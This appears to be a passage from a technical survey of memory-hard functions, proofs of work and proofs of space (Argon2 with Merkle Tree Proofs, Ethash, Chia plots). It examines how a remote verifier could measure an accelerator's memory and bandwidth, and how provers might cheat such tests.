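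For the real Argon2i with 1 GiB, Biryukov and colleagues estimate that the attack saves a factor of 3 with three passes, 2.5 with four and 2 with six. The factor grows by about 0.5 each time the memory doubles, so with three passes it would be about 6 at 64 GiB. To rule the attack out, they require the number of passes to exceed log₂(memory) − 26. They don't give the unit of memory, but if it is bytes, five passes would be enough for 1 GiB, which doesn't fit the factor of 2 they report for six. Argon2id resists attack better because the cheat can plan ahead for only half a pass. The best attack they know saves a factor of 2.1 with one pass and 1.33 with more than one.

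A single decoy gains little from alternating phases, because it still needs nearly all the memory at the peaks. An owner who claims several accelerators but has only one would gain more, if the tests start at different moments and the peaks don't coincide.

### Checking a few blocks

With plain Argon2, the verifier still has to repeat the run. Biryukov and Khovratovich (2016), in *Egalitarian computing*, proposed a cheaper check, the Merkle Tree Proof (MTP). They wanted a cryptocurrency puzzle that takes 2 GiB to solve and almost nothing to check. The prover works as follows:

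1. Run one pass of Argon2d on the challenge and keep all the blocks.
2. Commit to all of them by computing the root of a hash tree.
3. Hash the challenge, the root and a freely chosen number. The result selects a block. Hash the result together with that block to select another, and continue until 70 blocks have contributed.
4. If the last hash ends in enough zeros, send the proof. Otherwise choose another number and repeat step 3.

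For each of the 70 blocks, the proof contains the two blocks used to compute it, plus the hashes that connect all three to the root. The verifier recomputes the 70 blocks and compares. Biryukov and Khovratovich expect a desktop computer to fill the memory and build the tree in about 0.7 seconds, and the proof is 187 KiB. A larger memory only lengthens the paths through the tree, so by the same formula a proof for 64 GiB would be 198 KiB.

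A sample of 70 blocks out of two million will nearly always miss a single false one, so the zeros must appear in a hash that depends on all 70 blocks. If they had to appear in the hash of the last block, a cheat could keep replacing that block until its hash had the zeros.

### Steering the references

In 2017 Itai Dinur and Niv Nadler showed that a cheat who falsifies a few blocks can avoid Argon2d's steep tradeoff on the rest, contrary to what Biryukov and Khovratovich had assumed. The content of a block in Argon2d determines where the next reference goes, so the cheat can use a false block to influence the references that follow it.

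In this attack, every twentieth block is false. The cheater chooses each false block by searching for a value that sends the next 19 references to other false blocks, to places shortly after them, or to blocks in the same stretch. The cheater can then rebuild any block from the false ones with about 17 calls to the compression function on average. The search counts upward from a fixed starting value, so each false block can be stored as a count of about 55 bits instead of the full 1 KiB.

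This cuts memory about 3,000-fold, from 2 GiB to less than a megabyte, and takes 173 times the computation, when by the designers' analysis it should have taken about 10 million times. On a chip, the cheat's area-time product is 113 times lower than the honest prover's. Finding the false blocks takes 2^64 steps, but a cheat only has to do this once, because the challenge affected only the beginning of the memory. With only 2^48 steps of preparation, the advantage is still more than 60-fold.

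The proof also had simpler flaws. It didn't connect the 70 selected blocks to the root, only the blocks used to compute them. Marc Bevand explains on mrb's blog that a prover could therefore fill the tree with zeros and compute the selected blocks as needed. He found this independently, then saw that Dinur and Nadler had already reported it. A prover could also reuse most of its blocks from an earlier challenge.

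Biryukov and Khovratovich revised the protocol in late 2017. Every call to the compression function takes a hash of the challenge and the block's position, so blocks prepared for one challenge are useless for another. The proof also connects the selected blocks to the root, and the verifier checks their positions. The new inputs take up 48 of the 1,024 bytes in each block, which improves the tradeoff attack by less than 5 percent.

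A cheat can still try to steer, but it has to find the false blocks after the challenge arrives. By Dinur and Nadler's formula, even steering from every eighth block would take about 33,000 times as much hashing as an honest run. The 70 samples would then miss all the false blocks only once in 11,500 attempts.

A live test is also harder to cheat than a cryptocurrency. A miner with one false block in 20 passes a check of 70 samples about once in 36 attempts, and it can keep trying. In a memory test, the verifier can wait for the root and then pick the blocks itself, which gives the prover one attempt. With 300 samples, a prover with the same share of false blocks would pass about once in five million tests, and the proof for 64 GiB would still be under a megabyte.

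### A proof for the data-independent case

The repaired protocol still relies on estimates of the resources needed to cheat in particular ways. *Provably Memory-Hard Proofs of Work With Memory-Easy Verification* (Blocki and Smearsoll, 2025) proves a general bound for protocols of this kind, as long as the memory-hard function is data-independent, which prevents a false block from redirecting any references.

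Their definition of soundness appears in a poster, Blocki and Smearsoll (2025), *Memory-Hard Proofs of Work*. A protocol is (*ε*, *C*)-sound if, for any prover,

Pr[the verifier accepts, and the prover's cumulative memory is at most *C*] ≤ *ε*

In other words, a prover who spends no more than *C* gets through with probability at most *ε*, whatever strategy it uses.

The proof marks each block green if it is consistent with the blocks it came from and red otherwise. A cheating prover does no work for red blocks, so they act like nodes removed from the graph. Random sampling keeps the number of red blocks small, and a depth-robust graph still has long paths after losing a few nodes, so the green part remains hard to compute. As in the proof for scrypt, a prover that succeeded with less memory could be used to compress a random oracle.

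With DRSample, a depth-robust graph, an honest prover needs time proportional to the number of blocks *N*, while a cheating prover's cumulative memory use is at least on the order of *N*²/log *N*. Proof size and checking time grow only as a power of log *N*. Blocki and Smearsoll show that Argon2i's proofs must grow much faster, at least about as fast as *N*^0.32, so using 32 times the memory makes the proof at least roughly three times as large.

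As with scrypt, this bound combined with a deadline gives only a weak minimum for average memory. If the deadline allows *N* rounds, the minimum is on the order of *N*/log *N* blocks, or 2.5 GiB out of 64 GiB if the unstated constant in the bound is one.

### Argon2 on the reference accelerator

Suppose a verifier asks for one pass of Argon2d over 64 GiB, receives the root on time, and finds no errors in the sampled blocks. If the deadline was less than 1.5 times the honest running time, the prover must have kept more than 32 GiB, assuming it had no attack better than the best known one. If the deadline was three times the honest running time, a third of the memory may have been enough.

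The number of lanes mostly determines whether the run also tests bandwidth. The designers' performance tests cover only ordinary processors, and in the 2015 specification Biryukov and colleagues report 5.4 GB/s for Argon2d on a laptop. The RFC's setting for back-end servers takes half a second for 4 GiB, so 64 GiB would take about 8 seconds at the same rate. That run would move 137 GB, as much as scrypt with a 64 GiB table. The server would therefore average 17 GB/s, which is 0.5 percent of what an H100's memory can deliver.

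With the recommended four lanes, an H100 would hardly do better. Each lane has to finish a block before it can determine where to read next. If a read takes half a microsecond, four lanes complete at most 8 million blocks per second, and 64 GiB takes 8 seconds again. Argon2id, which a 2026 test runs on an H100, does let the chip fetch blocks early in the first half of the first pass. Argon2 allows about 16 million lanes, and the H100 would need more than 800 to use all its bandwidth, even if the hashing itself took no time.

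At full bandwidth, the run would take 41 milliseconds. The chip would have to compute 1.6 billion blocks per second, each with 512 multiplications and several times as many simpler operations. This would use a large share of its integer arithmetic capacity, so a real implementation may well run slower.

Too many lanes would let a prover cheat by using less memory. In a single pass, no other lane reads the last segment of a lane, so the prover can compute the last segments in batches and reuse the same space for each batch. If the verifier asks for 8,000 lanes but 800 are enough to keep the chip running at full speed, the prover can use ten batches without losing time and needs only 78 percent of the memory.

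A many-lane run would be hard to split between machines. If two machines each held half the lanes, half the references in the last three segments would cross between them, about 26 GB in total. To finish in 41 milliseconds, they would need a connection that carries more than 600 GB/s. But 41 milliseconds is close to the network delay to a distant verifier. Extra passes would lengthen the run, but the Merkle Tree Proof covers only one pass, so the verifier would have to repeat the computation or ask for many separate runs.

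## Ethash: a working test of memory bandwidth

To measure an accelerator's memory bandwidth remotely, a verifier needs a task that keeps the memory busy for whole seconds and takes little work to check. Ethash, which has both properties, was the mining function of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, from July 2015 to September 2022. Miners ran it mostly on graphics cards (GPUs). McDonald estimates in *Ethereum Emissions* (2021) that the network drew about 3.3 gigawatts at its peak. As with Litecoin, a miner earns a reward by finding an input whose hash falls below a threshold. *Dagger-Hashimoto*, a page of Ethereum's documentation about an earlier version of the function, gives two design goals: special-purpose chips should gain as little as possible, and a computer with few resources should be able to check a result.

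### A small cache and a large dataset

Ethash uses two public tables, a cache and a dataset 64 times as large. In the Ethereum Foundation's specification, *ethereum.ethash*, the cache starts at 16 MiB and the dataset at 1 GiB. Miners recompute both every 30,000 blocks, and the dataset grows by 8 MiB each time. When Ethereum stopped mining, the dataset had reached about 5 GiB and the cache about 80 MiB.

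The dataset consists of 64-byte items. To make an item, the miner hashes a cache entry, mixes in 256 more entries one at a time, and hashes the result. The choice of each added entry depends on the current value, but the items don't depend on one another, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once.

With the dataset in memory, the miner computes a hash as follows:

1. Hash the block's header together with a freely chosen number, and write the 64-byte result twice to form a 128-byte "mix".
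2. Use part of the mix to select a 128-byte row of the dataset.
3. Read the row and blend it into the mix, with one multiplication and one exclusive-or for every four bytes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until 64 rows have gone in.
5. Compress the mix to 32 bytes and hash it again. If the output is below the threshold, the miner wins.

Each address depends on the rows before it, so the 64 reads of one hash must happen in order. But a miner can work on many hashes at once, all reading the same dataset. Parallel runs of scrypt each need their own table, whereas parallel Ethash hashes can use all the memory bandwidth while still requiring one large table.

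### Checking with the cache alone

A verifier that has only the cache can recompute the dataset rows that a hash used. Each hash uses 64 rows of two items, and recomputing each item takes 256 cache reads, so a check takes 32,768 reads, or 2 MiB of traffic. A prover with the dataset reads only 8 KiB per hash.

The verifier also has to build the cache. *C/C++ implementation of Ethash*, the documentation of a software library, reports that this takes about half a second for a cache of roughly the original size. A 64 GiB dataset would need a 1 GiB cache, which would take half a minute to build at the same rate.

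The threshold lets the verifier estimate a hash rate from a small sample. Suppose it sends a fresh challenge in place of the block header and asks for every number whose hash falls in the lowest millionth of the range. A prover that computes 400 million hashes per second will find about 400 such numbers per second, give or take 20. Checking those 400 takes 13 million cache reads, which an ordinary computer can do in a second or two. Over ten seconds, the statistical error falls from 5 percent to 1.6 percent, and a network delay of 50 milliseconds is only 0.5 percent of the test.

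### The ceiling, and how close real cards come

Each hash reads 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. The reference accelerator therefore cannot exceed

3.35 × 10^12 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 409 million hashes per second

The same division gives 244 million hashes per second for the PCIe version of the H100 and 476 million for the NVL. To approach its ceiling, a chip has to hide its memory latency by working on many hashes at once. If one read takes half a microsecond, a hash takes at least 32 microseconds, so the reference accelerator needs about 13,000 hashes in progress at any moment.

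The table makes the same calculation for six graphics cards and compares it with their actual speeds, in millions of hashes per second.

| Card | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling | Actual rate | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1060 | 192 GB/s | 23.4 | 20.6 | 88% |
| RX 580 | 256 GB/s | 31.3 | 21 | 67% |
| GTX 1070 | 256 GB/s | 31.3 | 27.7 | 89% |
| Vega 56 (HBM) | 410 GB/s | 50 | 38 | 76% |
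| RTX 3090 | 936 GB/s | 114 | about 106 | 93% |
| Radeon VII (HBM) | 1,024 GB/s | 125 | 90 | 72% |

The rates for the GTX cards and the RX 580 come from benchmarks by Theodor Ghannam, which a chip engineer quotes in a 2019 forum discussion, *ProgPoW Audit Delay Issue*. The rate for the RTX 3090 is the product of McDonald's figures of 0.38 million hashes per joule and 280 watts. All six are consumer cards, although AMD also sold the Radeon VII's chip for data centers.

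Extra processing power made little difference. The GTX 1070 Ti has about a quarter more processing cores than the GTX 1070 but the same memory, and Ghannam measured 27.7 million hashes per second for both. The Radeon VII has twice as many memory connections as the Vega 56 and ran them 25 percent faster. Scaling the Vega 56's rate by both factors gives 95 million hashes per second, close to the actual 90 million. The Radeon VII's processor clock was also 23 percent higher, with no visible benefit.

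Ghannam also tested ProgPoW, a proposed replacement for Ethash that reads 256 bytes at a time instead of 128. On seven cards, the hash rate fell to between 47 and 60 percent of the Ethash rate. If memory bandwidth were the limit, doubling the read size would roughly halve the rate, which is about what happened, though ProgPoW also adds arithmetic that may account for some of the drop.

If an H100 came as close to its ceiling as these cards, it would compute between 270 and 380 million hashes per second. That range is too wide for a test, because a prover with a quarter less bandwidth could still score within it. The verifier would first have to measure genuine H100s with a dataset of the size it plans to use, since McDonald warns that rates may drop as the dataset approaches the limit of a card's memory. Tuning also affects the rate. Ghannam's cards ran at factory settings, while miners usually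 sped up the memory and slowed down the processor.

### Recomputing the dataset

A prover can cheat by using the verifier's method, storing only the cache and rebuilding rows when it needs them. But it has to read 32 KiB of cache to produce 128 bytes. To reach the reference accelerator's ceiling, it would have to read its cache at 256 × 3.35 = 858 TB/s. It would also need more than 200 trillion multiplications per second, over ten times what an H100 can do.

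A prover could instead store most of the dataset and rebuild the rest as needed. If it leaves out a share *x*, it reads 256*x* times as many bytes from the cache as an honest prover reads from main memory. Suppose its cache is on the chip and four times as fast as its main memory. It can leave out about 1.5 percent of the dataset without losing speed, because it reads from both memories at the same time. If it leaves out half, it runs 32 times slower than an honest prover with the same main memory.

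The prover also chooses which numbers to try, so it can abandon any hash that needs a missing row. But a hash can finish only if all 64 of its rows are present. With 1 percent of the dataset missing, the prover makes 1.4 times as many reads per finished hash as it would with the full dataset. With 5 percent missing it makes 7.6 times as many, and with 10 percent missing, 119 times as many.

Recomputing everything would therefore be worthwhile only on a machine with enormous on-chip bandwidth. The newest Litecoin miners may have enough, but they only need room for small tables, whereas the Ethash cache takes at least 16 MiB. An 80 MiB cache would still fit on a large server processor, but very few processors could hold the 1 GiB cache that goes with a 64 GiB dataset. A prover without such a processor would have to rebuild rows from main memory, at no more than 1/256 of an honest prover's speed.

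Designers can also make dataset entries take more power to rebuild. Like Ethash, RandomX, the mining function of the cryptocurrency Monero, generates a large dataset from a smaller cache. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) explains that RandomX's generating function is designed to use power while it waits for data from memory, to penalize chips that compute dataset entries as they go.

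An owner could also delete the dataset between tests and rebuild it when a challenge arrives. Rebuilding 64 GiB takes 17.6 TB of cache reads, which would occupy an H100's memory for at least five seconds, so the verifier has to require the first answers in less than five seconds.

### Mining chips

*EIP-1057*, the Ethereum Improvement Proposal for ProgPoW, estimates that a custom chip could be about 1,000 times as efficient as a GPU at Litecoin's version of scrypt, but only about twice as efficient at Ethash. An Ethash chip still needs gigabytes of external memory, and its designer can improve on a GPU only by removing the parts that Ethash doesn't use.

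Bitmain announced one of the first custom Ethash miners, the Antminer E3, in April 2018, with a rate of 180 million hashes per second, according to the mining pool 2Miners. In *ProgPoW Audit Delay Issue*, an engineer at the chip designer ePIC Blockchain wrote that the E3 matched six RX 570 graphics cards in price, speed and power, and that nobody would buy it because it had no resale value. Innosilicon advertised its A10 at 500 million hashes per second, but McDonald found a median of 374 million for one miner who had more than 300 of them. EIP-1057 suggests that custom chips may have supplied as much as 40 percent of the network's hashing. But the proposal was meant to shut those chips out, and McDonald concludes that Ethereum mining happened mainly on GPUs.

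Later machines did much better:

| Hardware | Hashes per second | Energy per hash | Price per billion hashes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | about 106 million | 2.6 microjoules | – |
| GPUs bought by the mining company Hut 8, 2021 | 1,600 billion in all | 2.5 microjoules | $18,750 |
| Bitmain E11 | 9.5 billion | 0.26 microjoules | – |
| Jasminer X44-P | 23.4 billion | 0.10 microjoules | $491 |

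The figures for the X44-P come from a 2026 listing, Kryptex's *Jasminer X44-P 23Gh*, and those for the E11 from a reseller's page, Million Miner's *Jasminer X44-P (23.4Gh)*. The X44-P uses about 1/26 as much energy per hash as an RTX 3090. It also costs 1/38 as much as Hut 8's cards did for the same speed, but that exaggerates the technical advantage because Hut 8 bought during a mining boom. By 2026 only smaller currencies still used Ethash, so an X44-P earned about $20 a day.

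The improvement seems to come from a different kind of memory. TechInsights' *SunLune Jasminer X4 Near Memory Etherium Miner with Wafer-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding* describes a related machine whose maker bonded whole wafers directly together, placing the memory right against the circuits that use it. EIP-1057's factor of 2 was for a chip with external memory.

A verifier who used Ethereum's last dataset could mistake one $11,500 X44-P for dozens of H100s. If the X44-P reads 8,192 stored bytes per hash, it moves 192 TB/s, as much as 57 H100s. But Million Miner lists it with only 12 GB of memory, so a 64 GiB dataset would not fit.

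ProgPoW took another approach to chips like this by making the task use most of a GPU. It adds random arithmetic and reads from a small on-chip cache, and it changes the sequence of operations every ten blocks. According to EIP-1057, this should reduce a custom chip's advantage to a factor of 1.1 or 1.2. Chip designers disagreed. An employee of Linzhi, which was developing an Ethash miner, cited an estimate that the random arithmetic would add only about 1 percent to a chip's cost and power. The ePIC engineer replied that Linzhi had left out the cache, which is much harder to build. Ethereum never adopted ProgPoW, so the disagreement was never settled in the market.

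### Energy and bandwidth-hard functions

Ren and Devadas proposed a theory of why memory traffic should level the field in 2017, when they defined bandwidth-hard functions. They consider a chip with a limited cache. Moving a byte between cache and memory takes energy *c_b*, and hashing a byte takes *c_r*, so a run that moves *B* bytes and hashes *R* bytes uses

*c_b* · *B* + *c_r* · *R*

A function is bandwidth-hard if a custom chip cannot bring this total much below what an ordinary computer uses. The function can still qualify if the chip avoids memory reads by recomputing data, as long as the extra hashing cancels the saving. In the pebbling game that models this, red pebbles stand for labels in the cache and are limited in number, while blue pebbles stand for labels in memory. Changing a pebble's color adds *c_b* to the total.

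Ren and Devadas put the energy used for SHA-256 hashing at about 30 nanojoules per byte on an ordinary processor and 0.0012 on a custom chip, a ratio of 25,000. Memory transfers use similar amounts of energy on both, about 0.5 and 0.3 nanojoules per byte. If every hashed byte has to come from memory, the chip's energy advantage falls to (0.5 + 30) ÷ (0.3 + 0.0012), or about 100. It falls to about 7 if the function uses AES encryption, for which ordinary processors have special circuits.

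At 0.3 nanojoules per byte, reading the 8,192 bytes for an Ethash hash takes 2.5 microjoules. GPUs used almost exactly that much, though the match is partly coincidence because their figure covers the whole card's energy use. The X44-P uses one twenty-fifth as much. Ren and Devadas had argued that custom chips and ordinary computers would stay roughly level because both would adopt better memory as it appeared, but for Ethash the custom chips adopted it first.

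The theory has become more rigorous since. Blocki, Ren and Zhou (2018), in *Bandwidth-Hard Functions*, proved that for data-independent functions the two-color game gives a valid lower bound on energy, even against a cheat who encodes labels in unexpected ways. They also connected energy to cumulative memory complexity (CMC). If labels have *w* bits and the cache is small, the energy must be at least on the order of

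√(*c_b* · *c_r* · CMC/*w*)

where the two costs are now per label. For scrypt with *N* blocks, this works out at *N* · √(*c_b* · *c_r*). An extended version, Blocki, Liu and colleagues' *Bandwidth-Hard Functions* (2024), raised the bound for scrypt to the order of *N* · *c_b*, the best possible. Ren and Devadas had reached the same bound only by assuming that chips fetch data in large pieces. The paper also shows that Argon2i and DRSample are bandwidth-hard if the memory is large enough compared with the cache.

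Despite the name, a verifier can't use these bounds to determine how fast a prover's memory is, because a slow machine that takes an hour to use the same energy satisfies them as well as an H100 does.

### Functions with a fixed table

Static memory-hardness describes Ethash better than most definitions of memory-hardness, which count only the memory that a function fills while it runs. Under those definitions, a short run cannot require much memory. One Ethash hash reads only 8 KiB, but a miner needs gigabytes to compute it quickly. In *Static-Memory-Hard Functions, and Modeling the Cost of Space vs. Time*, Dryja, Liu and Park define a function in two parts. The first produces a large public table, and the second uses that table to compute an output from an input. The function is static-memory-hard if someone who tries to avoid storing the whole table must either store nearly as much data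 anyway or use a large amount of working memory for every evaluation.

Their constructions label a graph of *n* nodes and keep about √*n* labels as the table. A cheater who stores substantially less needs at least a full table's worth of working memory, for about √*n* steps in the simpler construction and about *n* steps in the stronger one. The proof uses a game with "magic" pebbles, which represent the data a cheater stored in advance. The player may place these pebbles anywhere at any time but can never remove them.

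Ethash offers no such guarantee. A prover without the dataset can always compute entries from the cache, which is 64 times smaller, and only loses speed. Researchers had met this problem in the 2000s, when they designed memory-bound functions to slow down spammers. They wanted to distribute a large random table as a short program, but a spammer might then use the program to generate entries inside the processor's cache and rarely go to memory. Ethash allows the same shortcut because its verifier uses it to check proofs without storing the dataset. With a table that had no shortcut, the verifier would need as much storage as the prover.

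### Total bandwidth and capacity per device

McDonald explains that analysts could not count the Ethereum network's hashes directly, so they inferred the rate from the threshold and how often miners met it. The estimate for May 20, 2021 was 643 trillion hashes per second. At 8,192 bytes per hash, that is 5.3 million TB/s, the bandwidth of about 1.6 million H100s. This total does not show how many devices contributed. McDonald had the same problem with individual accounts at a mining pool, where a few "workers" had very high hash rates, possibly because their owners had registered many machines under one name. A verifier who set Ethereum's last dataset as a test could not distinguish one H100 from four RTX 3090s.

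A device needs enough memory to hold the whole dataset if it is to store a full copy. Ethereum's dataset passed 4 GiB after 384 increases, and graphics cards with 4 GiB could no longer hold it. None of the six cards in the table above could hold a 64 GiB dataset, since the largest has 24 GB. Several cards could still compute hashes together if each stored part of the dataset, but nearly every hash would then need data from more than one card.

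## Chia: storing a table that inverts a function

An Ethash miner shows it has a large table by reading from it as fast as possible. Chia, a cryptocurrency that launched in March 2021, instead rewards people for keeping a table on disk and reading a few entries when a challenge arrives. Chia Network's *Chia Green Paper* (2026) calls these people farmers and their files plots. A farmer does a lot of computation once to make the plot, and very little after that.

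A verifier needs only a short seed to start such a test. Graph-based proofs of space, such as Filecoin's, also require the prover to commit to its labels before the first challenge.

### Looking up the answer

The verifier and the prover agree on a function *f* that maps *N* inputs to *N* outputs. In practice this is a hash function with the seed mixed in. The prover computes *f* for every input and stores the inputs in a table sorted by output. The verifier then picks a random output *y* and asks for an input *x* with *f(x)* = *y*. The prover looks up *y* in the table, and the verifier computes *f* once to check the answer.

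With *N* = 2^34, the table of sorted inputs takes up 73 GB, nearly all of an H100's memory. A prover could cheat by not storing the table and trying every input instead, which takes 17 billion hashes. A method that Martin Hellman proposed in 1980 for breaking ciphers lets it cheat far more efficiently.

### Hellman's chains

The method is simplest when *f* is a permutation, which means that every output comes from exactly one input. Anyone who keeps applying a permutation eventually returns to the starting point. For example, let *f(x)* be the remainder of 5*x* + 3 after division by 16. (Unlike a hash function, this one is easy to invert with algebra.) Starting from 0, it runs through all 16 values:

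0 → 3 → 2 → 13 → 4 → 7 → 6 → 1 → 8 → 11 → 10 → 5 → 12 → 15 → 14 → 9 → 0

The cheat stores only every fourth value: 0, 4, 8 and 12. Suppose the verifier asks for the input that produces 1. The cheat applies *f* to 1 and gets 8, which it has stored. It then goes back to the stored value before 8, which is 4, and walks forward through 7 and 6 to 1. The answer is 6, the value just before 1. This took four evaluations of *f* and a quarter of the memory.

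Every challenge takes four evaluations here, because the steps forward to the next stored value and the steps from the previous one always add up to the spacing. If the cheat stores *S* values, they lie *N/S* apart, so the number of evaluations *T* satisfies

*S* · *T* ≈ *N*

A real permutation usually splits into several cycles, but small tricks get around that, as Chia's founder, Bram Cohen, explains in *Beyond Hellman's time-memory trade-offs with applications to proofs of space*. Cryptographers have proved that no cheat can do much better against a random permutation.

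Hash functions are harder to attack because different inputs can have the same output. Once two chains reach the same value, they merge and cover the same ground from then on. Hellman's solution was to use many small tables, each with a slightly different version of *f*. Suppose each table has *m* chains of length *t*, and the cheat stores only their ends. New chains begin to run into old ones when *m* · *t*² reaches about *N*. At that point one table covers *m* · *t* ≈ *N/t* inputs, so the cheat needs about *t* tables. It stores *S* = *m* · *t* ends in total, and to answer a challenge it takes up to *t* steps in each of the *t* tables, so *T* = *t*². Therefore

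*S*² · *T* = (*m* · *t*²)² ≈ *N*²

With *N* = 2^34, a cheat who balances memory against time must store about 6.7 million values and compute about 6.7 million hashes. The values take up roughly 28 MB, and a single processor core could compute the hashes in about a second. If *f* were a permutation, 131,000 of each would be enough. Passing the simple lookup scheme is therefore almost no evidence that a prover is using 73 GB of memory.

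### A function that is hard to compute one value at a time

Hellman's chains work only if the cheat can quickly compute *f* for any value it reaches. In 2017 Hamza Abusalah, Joël Alwen, Cohen and three colleagues noticed that a proof of space doesn't need a function like that. An honest prover only has to be able to compute the whole table in a reasonable time. They proposed

*h(x)* = *g(x, x′)*, where *f(x)* = π(*f(x′)*)

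Here *f* is a permutation and *g* is a random-looking function of two inputs. The operation π must change every value and undo itself when repeated, as flipping all the bits does. Every *x* then has exactly one partner *x′*.

In the example permutation, *f*(0) = 3, or 0011 in binary, and flipping the bits gives 1100, or 12. The partner of 0 is the input for which *f* gives 12, which is 5, so *h*(0) = *g*(0, 5). To compute even this one value, a cheating prover has to invert *f*, which is the kind of problem the table was supposed to solve. The honest prover computes *f* for all inputs, sorts the results, pairs up the opposites, applies *g* to each pair and sorts again. This takes little more time per entry than the simple scheme.

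The prover answers a challenge *y* by sending both *x* and *x′*. The verifier couldn't find *x′* on its own, but with both values it can easily check that they are partners and that *g(x, x′)* = *y*.

A challenge has one answer on average, but about 37 percent have none and some have several. A cheat who throws away a tenth of the table still finds nine tenths of the answers, so the verifier must send many challenges and count the answers. Over 10,000 challenges, an honest prover finds 10,000 answers, give or take 100, while this cheat finds about 9,000.

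### What the lower bound guarantees

Abusalah and his colleagues proved that a prover with *S* bits of memory that inverts most values of *h* with *T* evaluations must satisfy, up to a constant,

*S*² · *T* ≥ *N*²

The proof is a compression argument, like the one for scrypt. Suppose that answering a challenge involves computing *h* for *T_g* new inputs. If *T_g* is less than √*T*, the prover inverts *h* using so few new inputs that it could be used to compress the outputs of *g*. If *T_g* is more than √*T*, the prover must keep finding partners, and it could be used to compress the outputs of *f*, because the second output in each pair follows from the first. Both cases save at least about *N*/√*T* bits, so the prover must store at least that many.

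The guarantee is very weak when measured in bytes. For *N* = 2^34 and a million evaluations, it is 17 million bits, or 2 MB, and the constant lowers it further. The proof also covers only values of *T* up to about *N*^(2/3).

The designers can strengthen the bound to *S^k* · *T* ≥ *N^k* by nesting the construction, using *h* in place of *f* and repeating. But even with unlimited nesting, the formula guarantees at most *N* bits of storage, which is 2 GB here. An honest prover stores about 146 GB for the basic version with this *N*.

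Hellman's attack still works in a slower form, since a cheat can use one set of chains to invert *f* while following another. The tradeoff is then *S*⁴ · *T* ≈ *N*⁴. For *N* = 2^34, a cheat could store about 154 million values, less than 1 percent of the table, and do as many evaluations. The formula leaves out constant factors, and the inventors expected the attack to matter only for extremely large tables.

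### The first format: seven tables

Chia's first format takes the nesting further. According to Chia Network's *Chia Proof of Space Construction* (2020), the plotting program works as follows:

1. Compute a hash for every *k*-bit number *x*, and sort the numbers by their hashes.
2. Find pairs of numbers whose hashes match, and compute a new hash for each pair.
3. Match the pairs with one another in the same way, then the groups of four, and so on, until each group contains 64 numbers.
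4. Sort these groups by their last hash.

Two hashes match if they fall into neighboring buckets and satisfy an arithmetic condition. The designers tuned this condition so that each entry finds one partner on average, which keeps every table at about 2^*k* entries. The buckets make matching fast because the program can find all the matches by reading sorted data in order, without random disk access.

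The finished plot contains the original pairs of numbers, five tables of pointers, each to the table before it, and the sorted final hashes. With *k* = 32, the smallest size Chia accepts, it takes up about 105 GB. To answer a challenge, a farmer looks for a final hash that starts with the same 32 bits as the challenge and follows the pointers back to 64 of the original numbers, which form a 256-byte proof. A verifier recomputes the hashes and checks all 63 matches.

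Most proofs don't win, so farmers first read only enough of a proof to find its quality, which decides whether it can win. The challenge determines which two of the proof's 64 numbers set its quality. It takes two disk reads to find out whether a proof exists and six more to find its quality. Chia Network's *Chia New Consensus* (2022) gives a time of about 70 milliseconds to check one branch on a slow hard disk.

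Chia's use of seven tables is a compromise. The first hash is still easy to compute for any *x*, so a cheat can use Hellman's method to replace the first table, which makes the plot 13 percent smaller. An eighth table would reduce this saving but double the length of the proof, the time to check it and the number of disk reads. The designers thought a cheat could also drop some bits from the first table, and perhaps a few from the second, but that going further would be impractical.

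### Compressed plots

Other developers soon went much further with programs that stored different data, from which a GPU could quickly rebuild a proof. In *Approaching the Next Generation of Proof of Space* (2024), Nicolas Halper reports that his own program, DrPlotter, reduced a plot by over 75 percent, from about 100 GiB to less than 25 GiB. In an April 2026 community call with Cohen and Halper, Chia Network (2026) put the reduction at about 50 percent for DrPlotter and a rival program. These programs required farmers to run GPUs at every challenge, and Chia began to resemble the energy-intensive mining it was meant to replace.

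Halper attributes the smaller plots to years of work on algorithms and very little to faster hardware. He writes that someone could have released DrPlotter's format on the day Chia launched if the methods had been known. A verifier who relies on the best published attack can therefore overestimate how much storage a correct answer requires. In 2020 that attack saved 13 percent, so a verifier would have concluded that a correct answer for an 80 GB table required about 70 GB, when by Halper's figure 20 GB would have been enough.

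### Making plots on demand

Farmers could also cheat by storing nothing and making a plot only when a challenge arrived. Chia sends a new challenge every 9.375 seconds and accepts a block up to about 28 seconds later. To reduce disk reads, a filter exempts most plots from each challenge. It originally let through one plot in 512, and by 2026 it let through one in 256. The filter depends on the plot's ID and the challenge, so a cheating farmer can choose an ID that passes and make only that plot, which then counts for as much as 512 stored plots, an attack Chia calls grinding.

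Halper reported that DrPlotter could do the necessary part of the plotting in under one second on eight H100s, and that such a cluster could imitate almost 1 PiB (1,024 TiB) of storage. A rough calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. At one second per plot, the cluster makes about nine plots between challenges. If each counts for 512 plots of 100 GiB, they represent about 470 TiB, so imitating 1 PiB would require a plot every half second.

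The cluster would have cost more than $300,000 to buy, much more than the disks, but an attacker could rent it by the hour. Halper estimated that fewer than 30,000 clusters would be enough to win most of Chia's blocks. At $30 an hour each, they would cost under $1 million an hour. He called this practically infeasible in 2024, because nobody could get that many H100s online, but expected it to become easier as the AI industry grew.

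### The second format: proof fragments and a chain

Chia's replacement keeps a single table of sorted data. Every plot uses *k* = 28 and takes up about 1 GiB. The table consists of proof fragments, which Chia Network's *Understanding the Next-Generation Proof of Space* describes as encrypted pieces of proofs with some bits removed.

A challenge selects two sets of fragments from the plot, and the farmer joins matching fragments into a chain of 16 links. The chain alone determines whether the farmer has won. Only a winner has to reconstruct the full proof, and has up to 20 seconds to do it. According to Chia Network, a Raspberry Pi 5, a small and cheap computer, takes less than 8 seconds.

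The chain makes it expensive to store shortened fragments. If a cheat leaves out one bit of every fragment, some fragments will seem to match when they don't. This happens at every link, so the false leads multiply along the chain. Chia Network gives these figures for each challenge:

| Bits dropped from each fragment | Hashes per challenge | Time at 10 billion hashes per second |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 60,000 | 6 microseconds |
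| 1 | about 536 million | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | over 23 trillion | 38 minutes |

The times are illustrative and assume that the work splits perfectly across a GPU. A farmer has to answer challenges all day, so even one missing bit wastes a lot of electricity. Chia estimates that the best a farmer could do with an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card that would draw more than 300 watts for this work, is to drop an average of 0.73 bits per fragment. That would save about 2.5 percent of the space, or less than 1 percent after accounting for the cost of the hardware.

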